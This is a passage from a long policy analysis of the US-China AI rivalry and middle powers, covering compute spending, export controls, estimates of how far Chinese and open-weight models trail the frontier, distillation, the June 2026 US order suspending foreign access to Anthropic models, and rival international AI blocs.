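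The rivalry may be one reason for these low prices and open releases. A company that cannot buy enough of the best chips has to train efficiently, and if it publishes its weights, customers can run the model on their own chips. But there are commercial reasons too. BCG notes that Chinese developers build on one another's published models, which helps them all improve. Meta began publishing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, when Chinese open models were not yet serious competitors. Some of these models would probably exist even without the rivalry.

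The American and Chinese governments both want other countries to use their technology, and neither has much interest in creating new competitors. A clinic in Kenya can benefit from a cheap Chinese model or an American cloud service, but this doesn't bring Kenya any closer to building a frontier model. Competition for customers therefore spreads the use of AI much more than its production.

### Whether the two countries are in a race

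American officials say their country is in an AI race. President Trump introduced his AI Action Plan in July 2025 at an event called "Winning the AI Race". The plan contains more than 100 federal actions, according to Davis Polk. The executive order he signed the same day says the United States must lead in frontier AI and "secure our continued technological dominance".

China's official goals also include overtaking other countries. In its 2017 AI plan, China aimed to catch up with the leading nations by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A newer programme, AI+, instead sets targets for use, with AI-enabled devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

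Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in the Foreign Affairs article that ThinkTankWeekly summarises that the United States and China are competing in several areas at once, not in a single race with one finish line and one winner. These areas are the best models, computing infrastructure, the technology other countries adopt, and AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not guarantee a lead in another, so he expects an "asymmetric" bipolar world in which the United States sells the most advanced services and China spreads cheaper technology and puts AI into machines.

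BCG and JPMorganChase describe a similar split. American companies and officials are betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting advantage, while China's leaders are betting on wide adoption, low costs and AI in physical industry. The spending figures support this account, since China's largest technology companies would have to spend more than six times what they did in 2025 to match American investment.

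Countries can compete even when their strategies differ. JPMorganChase treats the American and Chinese strategies as rival theories of how to win, and calls the contest "fundamentally a two-country race". American and Chinese companies want to supply the same countries, and each government has restricted inputs that the other needs. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* argues that governments and companies are racing even though none of them has a clear idea of what winning would mean.

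Under the stricter definition of an arms race, each side builds up because the other does. Chip policy fits this definition quite well, since Washington restricts chips because of China, and Beijing has responded by requiring state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. Capital spending fits it poorly, because American companies would have reason to outspend one another even without China, and Chinese companies have not tried to keep up. Spending accounts for much more of the gap in compute than chip policy does, so the word "race" describes the two governments' policies better than it explains why other countries are behind.

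### Evidence that could separate the causes

If American controls held third countries back, those countries' share of the world's AI hardware imports should have fallen after each new rule. This table uses the Federal Reserve's monthly data on imports of servers, graphics processors and related parts, and compares the first quarter of each year to avoid seasonal differences. Two rounds of chip controls came between the quarters shown in its first three rows.

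| First quarter | United States | China and Hong Kong | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the first chip controls | 27% | 26% | 48% |
| 2023, after the first controls | 28% | 20% | 52% |
| 2024, after the tightening | 30% | 20% | 49% |
| 2025, with the Diffusion Rule announced | 35% | 28% | 36% |

China's share fell after the first controls, as expected, while third countries' share rose. After the United States tightened the controls, third countries' share slipped from 52 to 49 percent by early 2024, so the controls may have had a small effect on them. Most of the fall came later, with the share at 41 percent in the last quarter of 2024, before the Diffusion Rule, and about 33 percent in May to July 2025. No new American limits on most third countries took effect in that period, but the American and Chinese shares both grew. Heavy buying in the United States and China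 therefore explains the pattern better than the export rules do. Third countries imported about 30 percent more in early 2025 than a year before, but American imports more than doubled.

The test has flaws. The customs categories include ordinary servers, and Mexico and Taiwan import parts for machines that they then sell to the United States. Some countries also report late, which may lower their share in the latest months. A better version would count only AI chips and leave out countries that import them mainly to assemble machines for export.

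The November 2026 rule allows a sharper test. Brazil now needs licences and Chile does not, so a drop in Brazil's chip purchases without a similar drop in Chile's would suggest the rule was responsible. Within Malaysia, researchers could compare local companies, which need licences, with American ones, which do not. If both kept buying at the same rate, the licences would have had little effect. If only the local companies bought less, the rivalry would be shifting chip ownership to the United States even while the total number of chips in Malaysia kept growing.

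If American companies cut their spending sharply while relations with China stayed as bad as they are now, and the American share of new compute then fell, that would be strong evidence that money matters more than the rivalry. If the share stayed high, export rules and government support would deserve more of the blame than the evidence so far supports.

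## Whether countries behind the frontier can stay close to it

According to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a December 2026 podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, the leading American developers have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese developers, yet the best Chinese models are only about six months behind. A country's developers can therefore have far less compute and still build models fairly close to the frontier. But China has far more chips and researchers than any middle power, so France or South Korea may not be able to stay as close.

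### How following works

A developer behind the frontier can save compute by reusing published methods, building on open-weight models, distilling stronger models or waiting for costs to fall.

Developers who know that something is possible can skip many failed attempts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although its makers had published limited information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason through a problem at length before answering, several other developers built similar models within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI still doubts that such spillovers can make up for the leaders' advantage in compute.

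Training material also gets cheaper with time. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, frontier developers pay a premium for the newest data sets and practice tasks, and sellers often offer them to everyone else for far less a few months later.

A developer that starts from an open-weight model doesn't have to pay for the original training. It can adapt the published weights to a particular purpose by training them a little further on its own data, such as Portuguese court rulings. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counted more than 100,000 such derivatives of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

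In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Frontier developers now teach their models many skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem repeatedly and training reinforces what worked. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* (October 2026), American companies use more than half of their computing power on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can save compute by copying the successful answers without running the failed attempts. The article cites a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model.

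Distillation is also a common and legitimate technique. The Allen Institute for AI used it to develop its open model Olmo 3 (CNAS, 2026). CNAS uses the term "adversarial distillation" for extracting a model's capabilities on a large scale, without authorisation, for a foreign adversary. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it wants tighter rules against its competitors. OpenAI, which has documented similar activity, also has an interest in it.

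Waiting also helps, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability keeps falling. If that cost falls by a factor of *k* each year, a developer with 1/*N* of the leader's budget can afford the leader's current model after ln *N* ÷ ln *k* years. For example, if costs fall to a third each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget waits about 2.1 years, and one with a hundredth waits about 4.2 years, only twice as long.

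Running a model of a given quality gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

### How long the lag is

Most estimates of the gap look backward, measuring how long ago the leader first matched the follower's current best model. A forward-looking gap, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the leader climbed from 100 to 110 points in six months and the follower has just reached 100. The follower is six months behind looking backward, but it will need a year to reach 110 if it improves half as fast as the leader did. Estimates also fluctuate because each developer releases a new model only every few weeks or months.

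Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On the same index, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The two averages cover different periods and different groups of models, since some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

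The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI gave 70 short tasks to two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

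The researchers also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which they estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was released. The institute's summary figure of 4 to 7 months therefore understates V4-Pro's lag on long tasks. The summary figure is still lower than the 6 to 10 months the institute measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

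At the time of these results, no open-weight model had matched the large jump in cyber capability that AISI saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's index of cyber capability. That may mean the gap had begun to widen again, but the two organisations used different tests.

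The true lag may be longer than public tests suggest. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests, whose questions anyone can see, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* (June 2026) reports his suggestion that Chinese developers "teach to the test", perhaps without meaning to. *How far behind are open models?* also finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. But it warns that private testers may rent open-weight models from hosting companies that run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. ChinaTalk's article adds two months to the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months before release.

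### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated how far behind China would be if it could not distil American models. As ChinaTalk explains, IFP starts from the 16-fold difference in AI compute, counting what Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP expects this difference to give the United States a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation reduces this lead by about 6.5 months, to about 6.5 months.

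A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so in this estimate each doubling of compute adds a little over three months to a developer's lead. That helps explain why Chinese developers can stay close with so few chips. If an American developer lost half its compute, its lead would shrink by only about three months.

The estimate for distillation is less certain than the measured lag. IFP had little direct evidence and relied partly on DeepSeek's own experiments. If compute matters somewhat less than IFP assumes, China's lag without distillation would be smaller than IFP estimates, and distillation would have saved fewer months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft reached a similar conclusion, that China's lag could almost double without distillation, but he may have relied on much the same evidence. Anthropic also says that distillation, along with loopholes in American export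 controls, has kept Chinese developers close to the frontier.

American developers have since taken steps against distillation that could also test these estimates. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users and look for suspicious patterns of questions. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If the reduction lasts and IFP is right, the Chinese lag should grow toward a year. If the reduction lasts but the lag stays near six months, distillation was probably less important than IFP thought.

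The measures may not work for long. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to stop others from copying its programming skills, because customers still see the code it writes and many of the steps it takes. A Chinese developer can run that code to check whether it works and then train on the successful examples.

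Reports from late 2026 suggest the gap between American and Chinese models is growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026) says the lag could reach nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and to American models' reasoning. Z.ai has reportedly delayed its releases because it has fewer advanced chips. On the Intelligence Index from the research firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

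That 18-point difference can't be compared with September's to show how much the gap has grown, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index in between. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes the earlier result, in which Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found the best open-weight model only three points behind the closed leader. The top score was about 63 on the version Mozilla used, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 on the next version.

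Mozilla also estimated open-weight models' lag behind closed ones from the length of tasks that models can complete, and got 4.4 months. It found that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. That forecast isn't very credible, because open-weight models improve partly by copying closed ones and have less to copy as they catch up. Mozilla also promotes open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

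| Who estimated it | Date | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 4 months |
| Tveit Ihle | By June 2026 | Chinese and American models, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Two Chinese models and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
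| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| IFP | Reported December 2026 | Chinese and American models | about 6.5 months |

### Whether middle powers can follow too

All of these estimates concern Chinese or open-weight models, and most of the leading open-weight ones are Chinese. Mistral's reported success against some Chinese models in October 2026 is hard to interpret without knowing which models and tests were involved. A proper comparison would test the best French, South Korean, Canadian, Indian, Japanese and Emirati models on the same version of an index as the American and Chinese leaders. Because the Artificial Analysis index has changed, even a ten-point gap between two published scores could come from differences in the tests alone.

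IFP's reasoning allows a very rough estimate of the lag. A developer with a hundredth of the leaders' compute is between six and seven doublings behind. At a little over three months per doubling, its models would be about 22 months behind, or 11 months if it could close half of that gap by copying, as China supposedly does. That is surprisingly close. But the relationship between compute and lag may not hold at that scale, and a developer that can barely afford one large training run has no money for a second if the first fails.

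A French company may also be less free to copy American models than a Chinese one. It sells to customers in the United States and needs American chips, so it has more to lose if Anthropic or OpenAI accuses it of breaking their terms. It could instead distil Chinese open-weight models where their licences allow it, but those models are some months behind the frontier.

The lag could also grow. RAND has modelled competition between blocs that differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware and capital they have. In the model, followers catch up with the leader under some conditions, but under others the gap becomes practically permanent because advanced AI speeds up the development of better AI or because widespread use pays for more investment. The measured lags come from years in which people still did most AI research, so they may be a poor guide if AI takes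 over much of that work.

Middle powers spend far less on AI than the leaders. Chatham House compares the European Union's €20 billion plan for computing centres with Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners announced. The EU plan is about 5 percent of the size. Gulf state funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, according to the Atlantic Council. That is about a thirtieth of the $700 billion or more that five American companies planned to spend in 2026.

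Money alone hasn't made the United Arab Emirates independent in AI. Chatham House points out that Stargate UAE, the country's giant data-centre project, relies on partnerships with the United States, Nvidia and OpenAI.

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that many national AI plans lack clear funding and technical expertise. Brookings doubts that separate national projects worth a few billion dollars each will change much. Such a project might still produce a useful model for Korean or Hindi speakers, but adapting an open-weight model would often cost a government less.

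### Proposals to pool resources

Several writers therefore want middle powers to build AI together. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* (February 2026) proposes that the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea share the cost of frontier development. It also suggests that they invest in new approaches, such as AI for robots, in case current methods reach their limits. Hindustan Times suggests CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model for sharing costs that no single country could afford.

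In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) argues that if frontier AI brings decisive power and the United States cannot be trusted to share it, the only route to real independence is a full attempt to build frontier models. He calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". According to Reed's summary of an interview with Leicht, this would cost about $500 billion over four years, shared among allied democracies. That is $125 billion a year, slightly less than the average planned spending of the five American companies in 2026, and far more than any middle power has committed.

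In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht says the project should work like a private AI company, with governments funding it but otherwise not interfering. He compares it to a warplane, which a country buys to have rather than to make a profit. This addresses a weakness in the comparison with Airbus, since an airliner can sell for decades, while a frontier model may face a nearly free open-weight alternative within a year.

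Leicht expects the United States to resist, perhaps with tariffs, less intelligence sharing or a ban on Nvidia chip exports. The project is meant to end dependence on the United States, but it could fail in its first years because it would still depend on American chips. The coalition would have to threaten to withhold goods that American companies need, such as Dutch chipmaking machines.

Leicht himself doubts some of the premises. He accepts that following closely may be good enough, that Washington may be more reliable than he fears, or that a new technical approach could let latecomers catch up. He would still prefer that allies secure access to American AI and use it well.

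### Whether following is just another kind of dependence

A country that follows the frontier needs others to keep publishing good models. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and they may start selling access to closed models if they need the revenue. Beijing could also stop them from publishing. The Atlantic Council notes that Chinese developers must register their models with the state before releasing them to the public.

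Countries that use Chinese models also depend indirectly on the United States, because Chinese developers learn from American models. If those developers learn less, the open-weight models that people download in Kenya or Brazil will improve more slowly. ChinaTalk's article argues that if American developers delayed their releases by six months, Chinese developers would have roughly six months less of new material to learn from.

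ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, considers distillation a bad strategy for China. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he banned the company's AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap with ByteDance's rivals but would hardly ever let the company overtake them. This limitation matters much less to a hospital that needs a reliable assistant than to a company that wants to lead.

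Countries behind the frontier also need chips to run AI models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files total about 1.56 terabytes. Running it takes at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and the configuration in Mozilla's report lists 64 or more. In that report, the best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below. A school with one server is therefore much further behind than the four-month lag suggests, unless it rents access to a larger model from someone with a data centre.

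Still, depending on open-weight models is less dangerous than depending on closed ones. If a supplier stops publishing new models, a country falls behind gradually and has time to look for another supplier, whereas users of Anthropic's closed models lost access at once in June 2026.

### The frontier premium and four possible futures

How much this matters depends on what the best models can do that cheaper ones cannot. Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues call this gap the frontier premium. In October 2026 they combined it with the speed of frontier progress to define four scenarios for middle powers: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

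Chokepoint World is a scenario that combines fast progress with a large gap. Huge amounts of compute bring large gains, developers learn to block distillation, and export controls preserve the American lead in chips. Chinese models fall far behind, and the US government keeps the best American systems for itself and selected partners. The other three scenarios combine fast progress with a small gap, slow progress with a large gap, and slow progress with a small gap.

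The Carnegie article acknowledges that the frontier's speed and the gap behind it are connected. If the frontier gains one point a month, a country four months behind is four points lower in quality. If the frontier speeds up to two points a month, that country is eight points lower, even though it is still only four months behind.

AI progress was fast in 2026. For example, the best score on Epoch AI's test of furniture assembly from photographs rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. Open-weight models were about seven months behind.

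The premium is harder to judge because it depends on the task. In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored about 17 percent higher than GLM-5.2 on an average of tests, but GLM-5.2 cost less than a tenth as much. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that companies might prefer Kimi K3 because it performed near the frontier for 40 percent less and they could run it themselves. The premium was probably small for summarising documents or answering routine questions. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found a much clearer difference in cybersecurity, where it judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

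Usage and spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, suggest that many customers use open-weight models when price matters and pay much more for closed models when quality matters. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, but closed models took 96 percent of its model revenue between May and September 2025. Open-weight models may have gained revenue in the year between the two figures. OpenRouter also serves mainly developers, and a health ministry might choose differently.

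The evidence from mid-2026 is consistent with fast progress and, for most everyday work, a small gap between the leaders and other countries. For cyber defence and long, complex tasks, the situation was already closer to Chokepoint World, the Carnegie scenario in which nobody can copy the leaders. Since then, limits on distillation and rented chips, two of the conditions it describes, have moved the situation further in that direction. But a lag of six to nine months is still well short of that scenario.

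Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, divides the possibilities differently, by whether AI models will become interchangeable and how much capital they will take to produce, and considers the market's structure unsettled. If models become interchangeable but stay expensive to make, few countries will produce them, but buyers may be able to switch suppliers as they do with oil. Middle powers would then be behind in production without depending on any one seller.

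The Carnegie paper recommends that governments keep several options open. According to the paper, control over something the AI leaders need is useful in almost every scenario, and most valuable in those where middle powers have the most to lose.

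## Whether access can be cut off, and what leverage other countries hold

In June 2026 the American government cut foreigners off from two frontier models for more than two weeks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known time the United States used export controls on a particular frontier model. The cutoff is the best test so far of how secure other countries' access is.

### The restrictions of June 2026

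Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In early April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations an early version, Mythos Preview, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June it announced that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would join them (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new group included suppliers of power, water and health care. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 of the countries, which includes Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

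A week later Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

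The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The number of approved organisations comes from a Reuters report relayed in Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5*.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Trusted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved American organisations |
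| 1 July | The public | American organisations; foreign partners' access unclear |

The public lost Fable 5 for 19 days, and the approved American organisations lost Mythos 5 for about two weeks. Foreign partners waited longer. When Fable 5 returned, the status of international Mythos 5 users such as the European Commission was still undefined, according to NDTV's *US Lifts Export Ban On Anthropic's Fable 5*. In its letter of 26 June, the Commerce Department had already allowed foreign employees of approved American companies to use Mythos 5.

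It is unclear how many of the newly announced partners abroad lost anything. The 2 June announcement concerned Mythos Preview, but the order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Some partners may have kept the older Preview model throughout. Others may not have had it yet, because each organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues present the order as a sudden reversal of the June announcement. That is a fair description of the policy, but it may overstate what the partners lost.

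OpenAI's newest model was also affected. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that there were 20. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited the release at the government's request, and objects to such a process becoming the default. Winter-Levy and his colleagues go further and say the government barred a public release. Either way, access was delayed rather than cut off, since nobody lost a model they were already using, and most Americans had to wait too. By late October the government had lifted its restrictions on both companies.

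### The legal ground and the reasons

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a military intelligence rule that applies to users from listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

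It is doubtful that a company exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export, even inside the United States. A foreigner who obtains a model's weights has probably received technology in this sense, but one who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that access amounts to release because customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But under the same provision, a company may give a foreigner in the United States a finished program without a licence, even though an expert could, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

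One company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government on 23 June. A court might narrow the government's power, but Anthropic had to comply within hours, so a foreign customer could lose access to a model long before a judge ruled.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to approve these letters. So the diplomats who would have to explain a cut-off to allies had no formal chance to object.

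The government's reason for the order remains uncertain. Anthropic says that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Mint relays a report that the trigger was Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China. According to NDTV, some observers see the order as a continuation of a political quarrel that began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without limits. Kessler said only that the department had evaluated the risks of disseminating the model.

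The reason matters to other countries because it affects how they should respond. If the problem was a weakness in an American company's safeguards, an allied government can only wait for the company to fix it. If the problem was a customer with Chinese ties, the government could, for example, vet companies that apply for access. If the reason was political, good behaviour abroad would not have helped.

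### Proof of dependence, or proof that cut-offs are costly

Winter-Levy and his colleagues see the episode as evidence that many countries have frontier AI only as long as Washington allows it. One department acted without warning, and American organisations regained the strongest model first. The government also keeps the power to restrict access, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

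These facts can also be read as more reassuring. The order hurt American customers as much as foreign ones, and the government lifted it after 18 days. Foreigners could also get most of what the order withheld from other sources. Anthropic says that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and several older American models could find the same software flaws that had worried officials. Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that its product was safe, but outsiders could repeat the comparison.

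The order hurt the United States too because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. The reassuring reading depends heavily on that inability, which may not last. Companies now have a good reason to identify foreign users, and Greenberg Traurig advises businesses to work out which of their users are foreign nationals. Once companies can do this, Washington could cut off foreigners without interrupting Americans' work, and it would have less reason to end the restriction quickly.

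The June cut-off is also weak evidence of how much damage a cut-off can do, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and few customers could have come to rely on it. The exceptions were companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model. A Spanish bank with such a system might have had to send its requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and check that its fraud warnings still worked. It would be far worse for a bank to lose a model it had used for two years, with no older version to fall back on.

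Competition between developers could also limit the harm from any single cut-off. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If so, an American order would withhold a given level of capability for about a year at most, unless it covered every American developer and Chinese developers fell further behind. A year's delay is an inconvenience for a hospital that uses AI for paperwork, but it could be disastrous for a cyber agency defending a power grid against attackers who already have the newer model.

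### Why a local data centre or a downloaded model helps only in part

A government worried about losing access might ask an American company to run its model in a local data centre. This would keep sensitive data in the country, but the June order would still have applied. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter covered "sending or taking" the models out of the United States as well as giving foreigners access to them. Moving a model's weights to a data centre in Paris is more plainly an export than answering a question from Paris, so local hosting might even give the US government a stronger legal basis for such an order.

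The chips in that data centre may also remain subject to American rules. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) says that the November 2026 limits on Chinese companies' remote access to chips apply well beyond the five countries that now need licences for ordinary purchases. Data centre owners anywhere must get a licence if they start providing large amounts of compute to Chinese companies on chips the rule covers. Owners who already did so had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

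The US government thus claims some control over how foreign owners use American chips long after delivery. This rule does not affect a data centre in France that serves only French hospitals. But the government could use the same legal method to impose other conditions, and lenders have noticed the risk. The law firm Dechert warns them that licensing problems could reduce a data centre's revenue and the value of the equipment that secures its loans.

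An open-weight model removes the danger of a sudden cut-off, because nobody can recall a file that a hospital has already copied. Export rules also exempt software already in wide circulation, which seems to apply better to published weights than to a closed model. A country can still be cut off from new chips, but the effects are slower. If it replaces a fifth of its AI chips each year as they wear out and its supplier stops selling, it would still have 80 percent of its chips after one year and 60 percent after two. The government would have time to negotiate or find another supplier, but it could not expand its services, and newer models may need hardware it cannot buy.

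### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organisation

Both powers have begun to offer other countries membership in international AI groups, as well as sales contracts. Members of the American-led Pax Silica can expect technology partnerships, manufacturing jobs and a place in AI supply chains, according to Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026). China's World AI Cooperation Organisation has 29 founding countries, including Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia. It offers them a voice in setting AI standards, and China's cheaper open models add to its appeal. None of these reported benefits guarantees that a member will keep its access to frontier models.

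The two groups also differ on whether a country can join both. The State Department has warned that no country "substantively engaging" in rival initiatives can have trusted status in Pax Silica. Beijing presents its organisation as open to all, and its embassy in Washington said that major countries should not own AI. If Kyle Chan is right that China is courting other countries because it still lacks a coalition, the organisation may stay open to all only while Beijing needs new members.

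Kazakhstan joined both groups within three weeks in the summer of 2026, testing how far a country can work with both. It has about 21 million people, and its critical minerals and cheap electricity are useful to companies that struggle to find data centre sites in the United States.

So far it has gained from both sides. The deal involving Nvidia for a "data centre valley" is worth up to $10 billion, while local officials put Chinese direct investment in the country at a record $2.8 billion in 2025. These figures are a poor guide to which partner matters more, because the first is the maximum value of a single project and the second is money that arrived across the whole economy in one year.

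Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told reporters that her country does not want a "binary choice" but is in a "very precarious spot". If Washington enforces its warning, Kazakhstan could lose the Nvidia chips that the data centre valley needs. If it leaves the Chinese-led organisation to protect that project, it will offend China, with which it shares a long border. The State Department has not defined "substantively", but it would be hard to argue that a founding member is not substantively engaged. Whether Kazakhstan can keep both the chips and its membership therefore depends on whether American officials decide to enforce the warning.

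### Aligning, hedging and building

Britain's alignment with the United States has given it early access to a frontier model, which few governments get. The UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, along with the American government and private organisations. But British users still lost the model on the same evening as everyone else. The reported suspension of Britain's technology deal in December 2025 arose from a dispute over food safety standards, so disagreements on other subjects can also disrupt an aligned country's technology ties.

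Indonesia has hedged by joining the Chinese-led organisation while seeking to work with the United States, which keeps Chinese and American suppliers competing for its business and its nickel. But in November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips for five countries, including Indonesia. Morrison Foerster reports that the US government cited the risk of chips being diverted, not Indonesia's choice of partners. Still, a country that does business with both sides is likely to have Chinese customers in its data centres, which is what the rule is designed to catch. A country that hedges can therefore lose access even if the United States never formally punishes it for hedging.

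France has tried to build its own AI models. Mistral gives French ministries and companies a supplier that the American government cannot order to switch off a model, which is a real gain in security. Yet French organisations were among those due to receive Mythos Preview in June, according to the list Glenbrook relays, so they evidently wanted an American model for cyber defence even though France has its own developer. French developers also train largely on American chips, so France has reduced its dependence on foreign models much more than on foreign hardware.

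Most governments will mix these strategies. A country could use an American model for cyber defence, where quality matters most, and keep a downloaded model ready for hospitals and tax offices, where a sudden interruption would do the most harm. This costs more than relying on one supplier, and the backup is useful only if staff test it regularly.

### Whether chokepoints give countries leverage

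Winter-Levy and his colleagues advise some middle powers to secure a position in the AI supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. The Dutch company ASML holds perhaps the best-known such position. It makes lithography machines, which print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto silicon. The most advanced chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes them.

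The Dutch government would find it hard to use ASML's machines as leverage against Washington. Most of Nvidia's AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, so the Dutch would have to stop deliveries to a Taiwanese company to hurt American ones. ASML would lose sales and its reputation as a reliable supplier. Washington could also withhold American parts that the machines need, including light sources that an ASML subsidiary makes in California.

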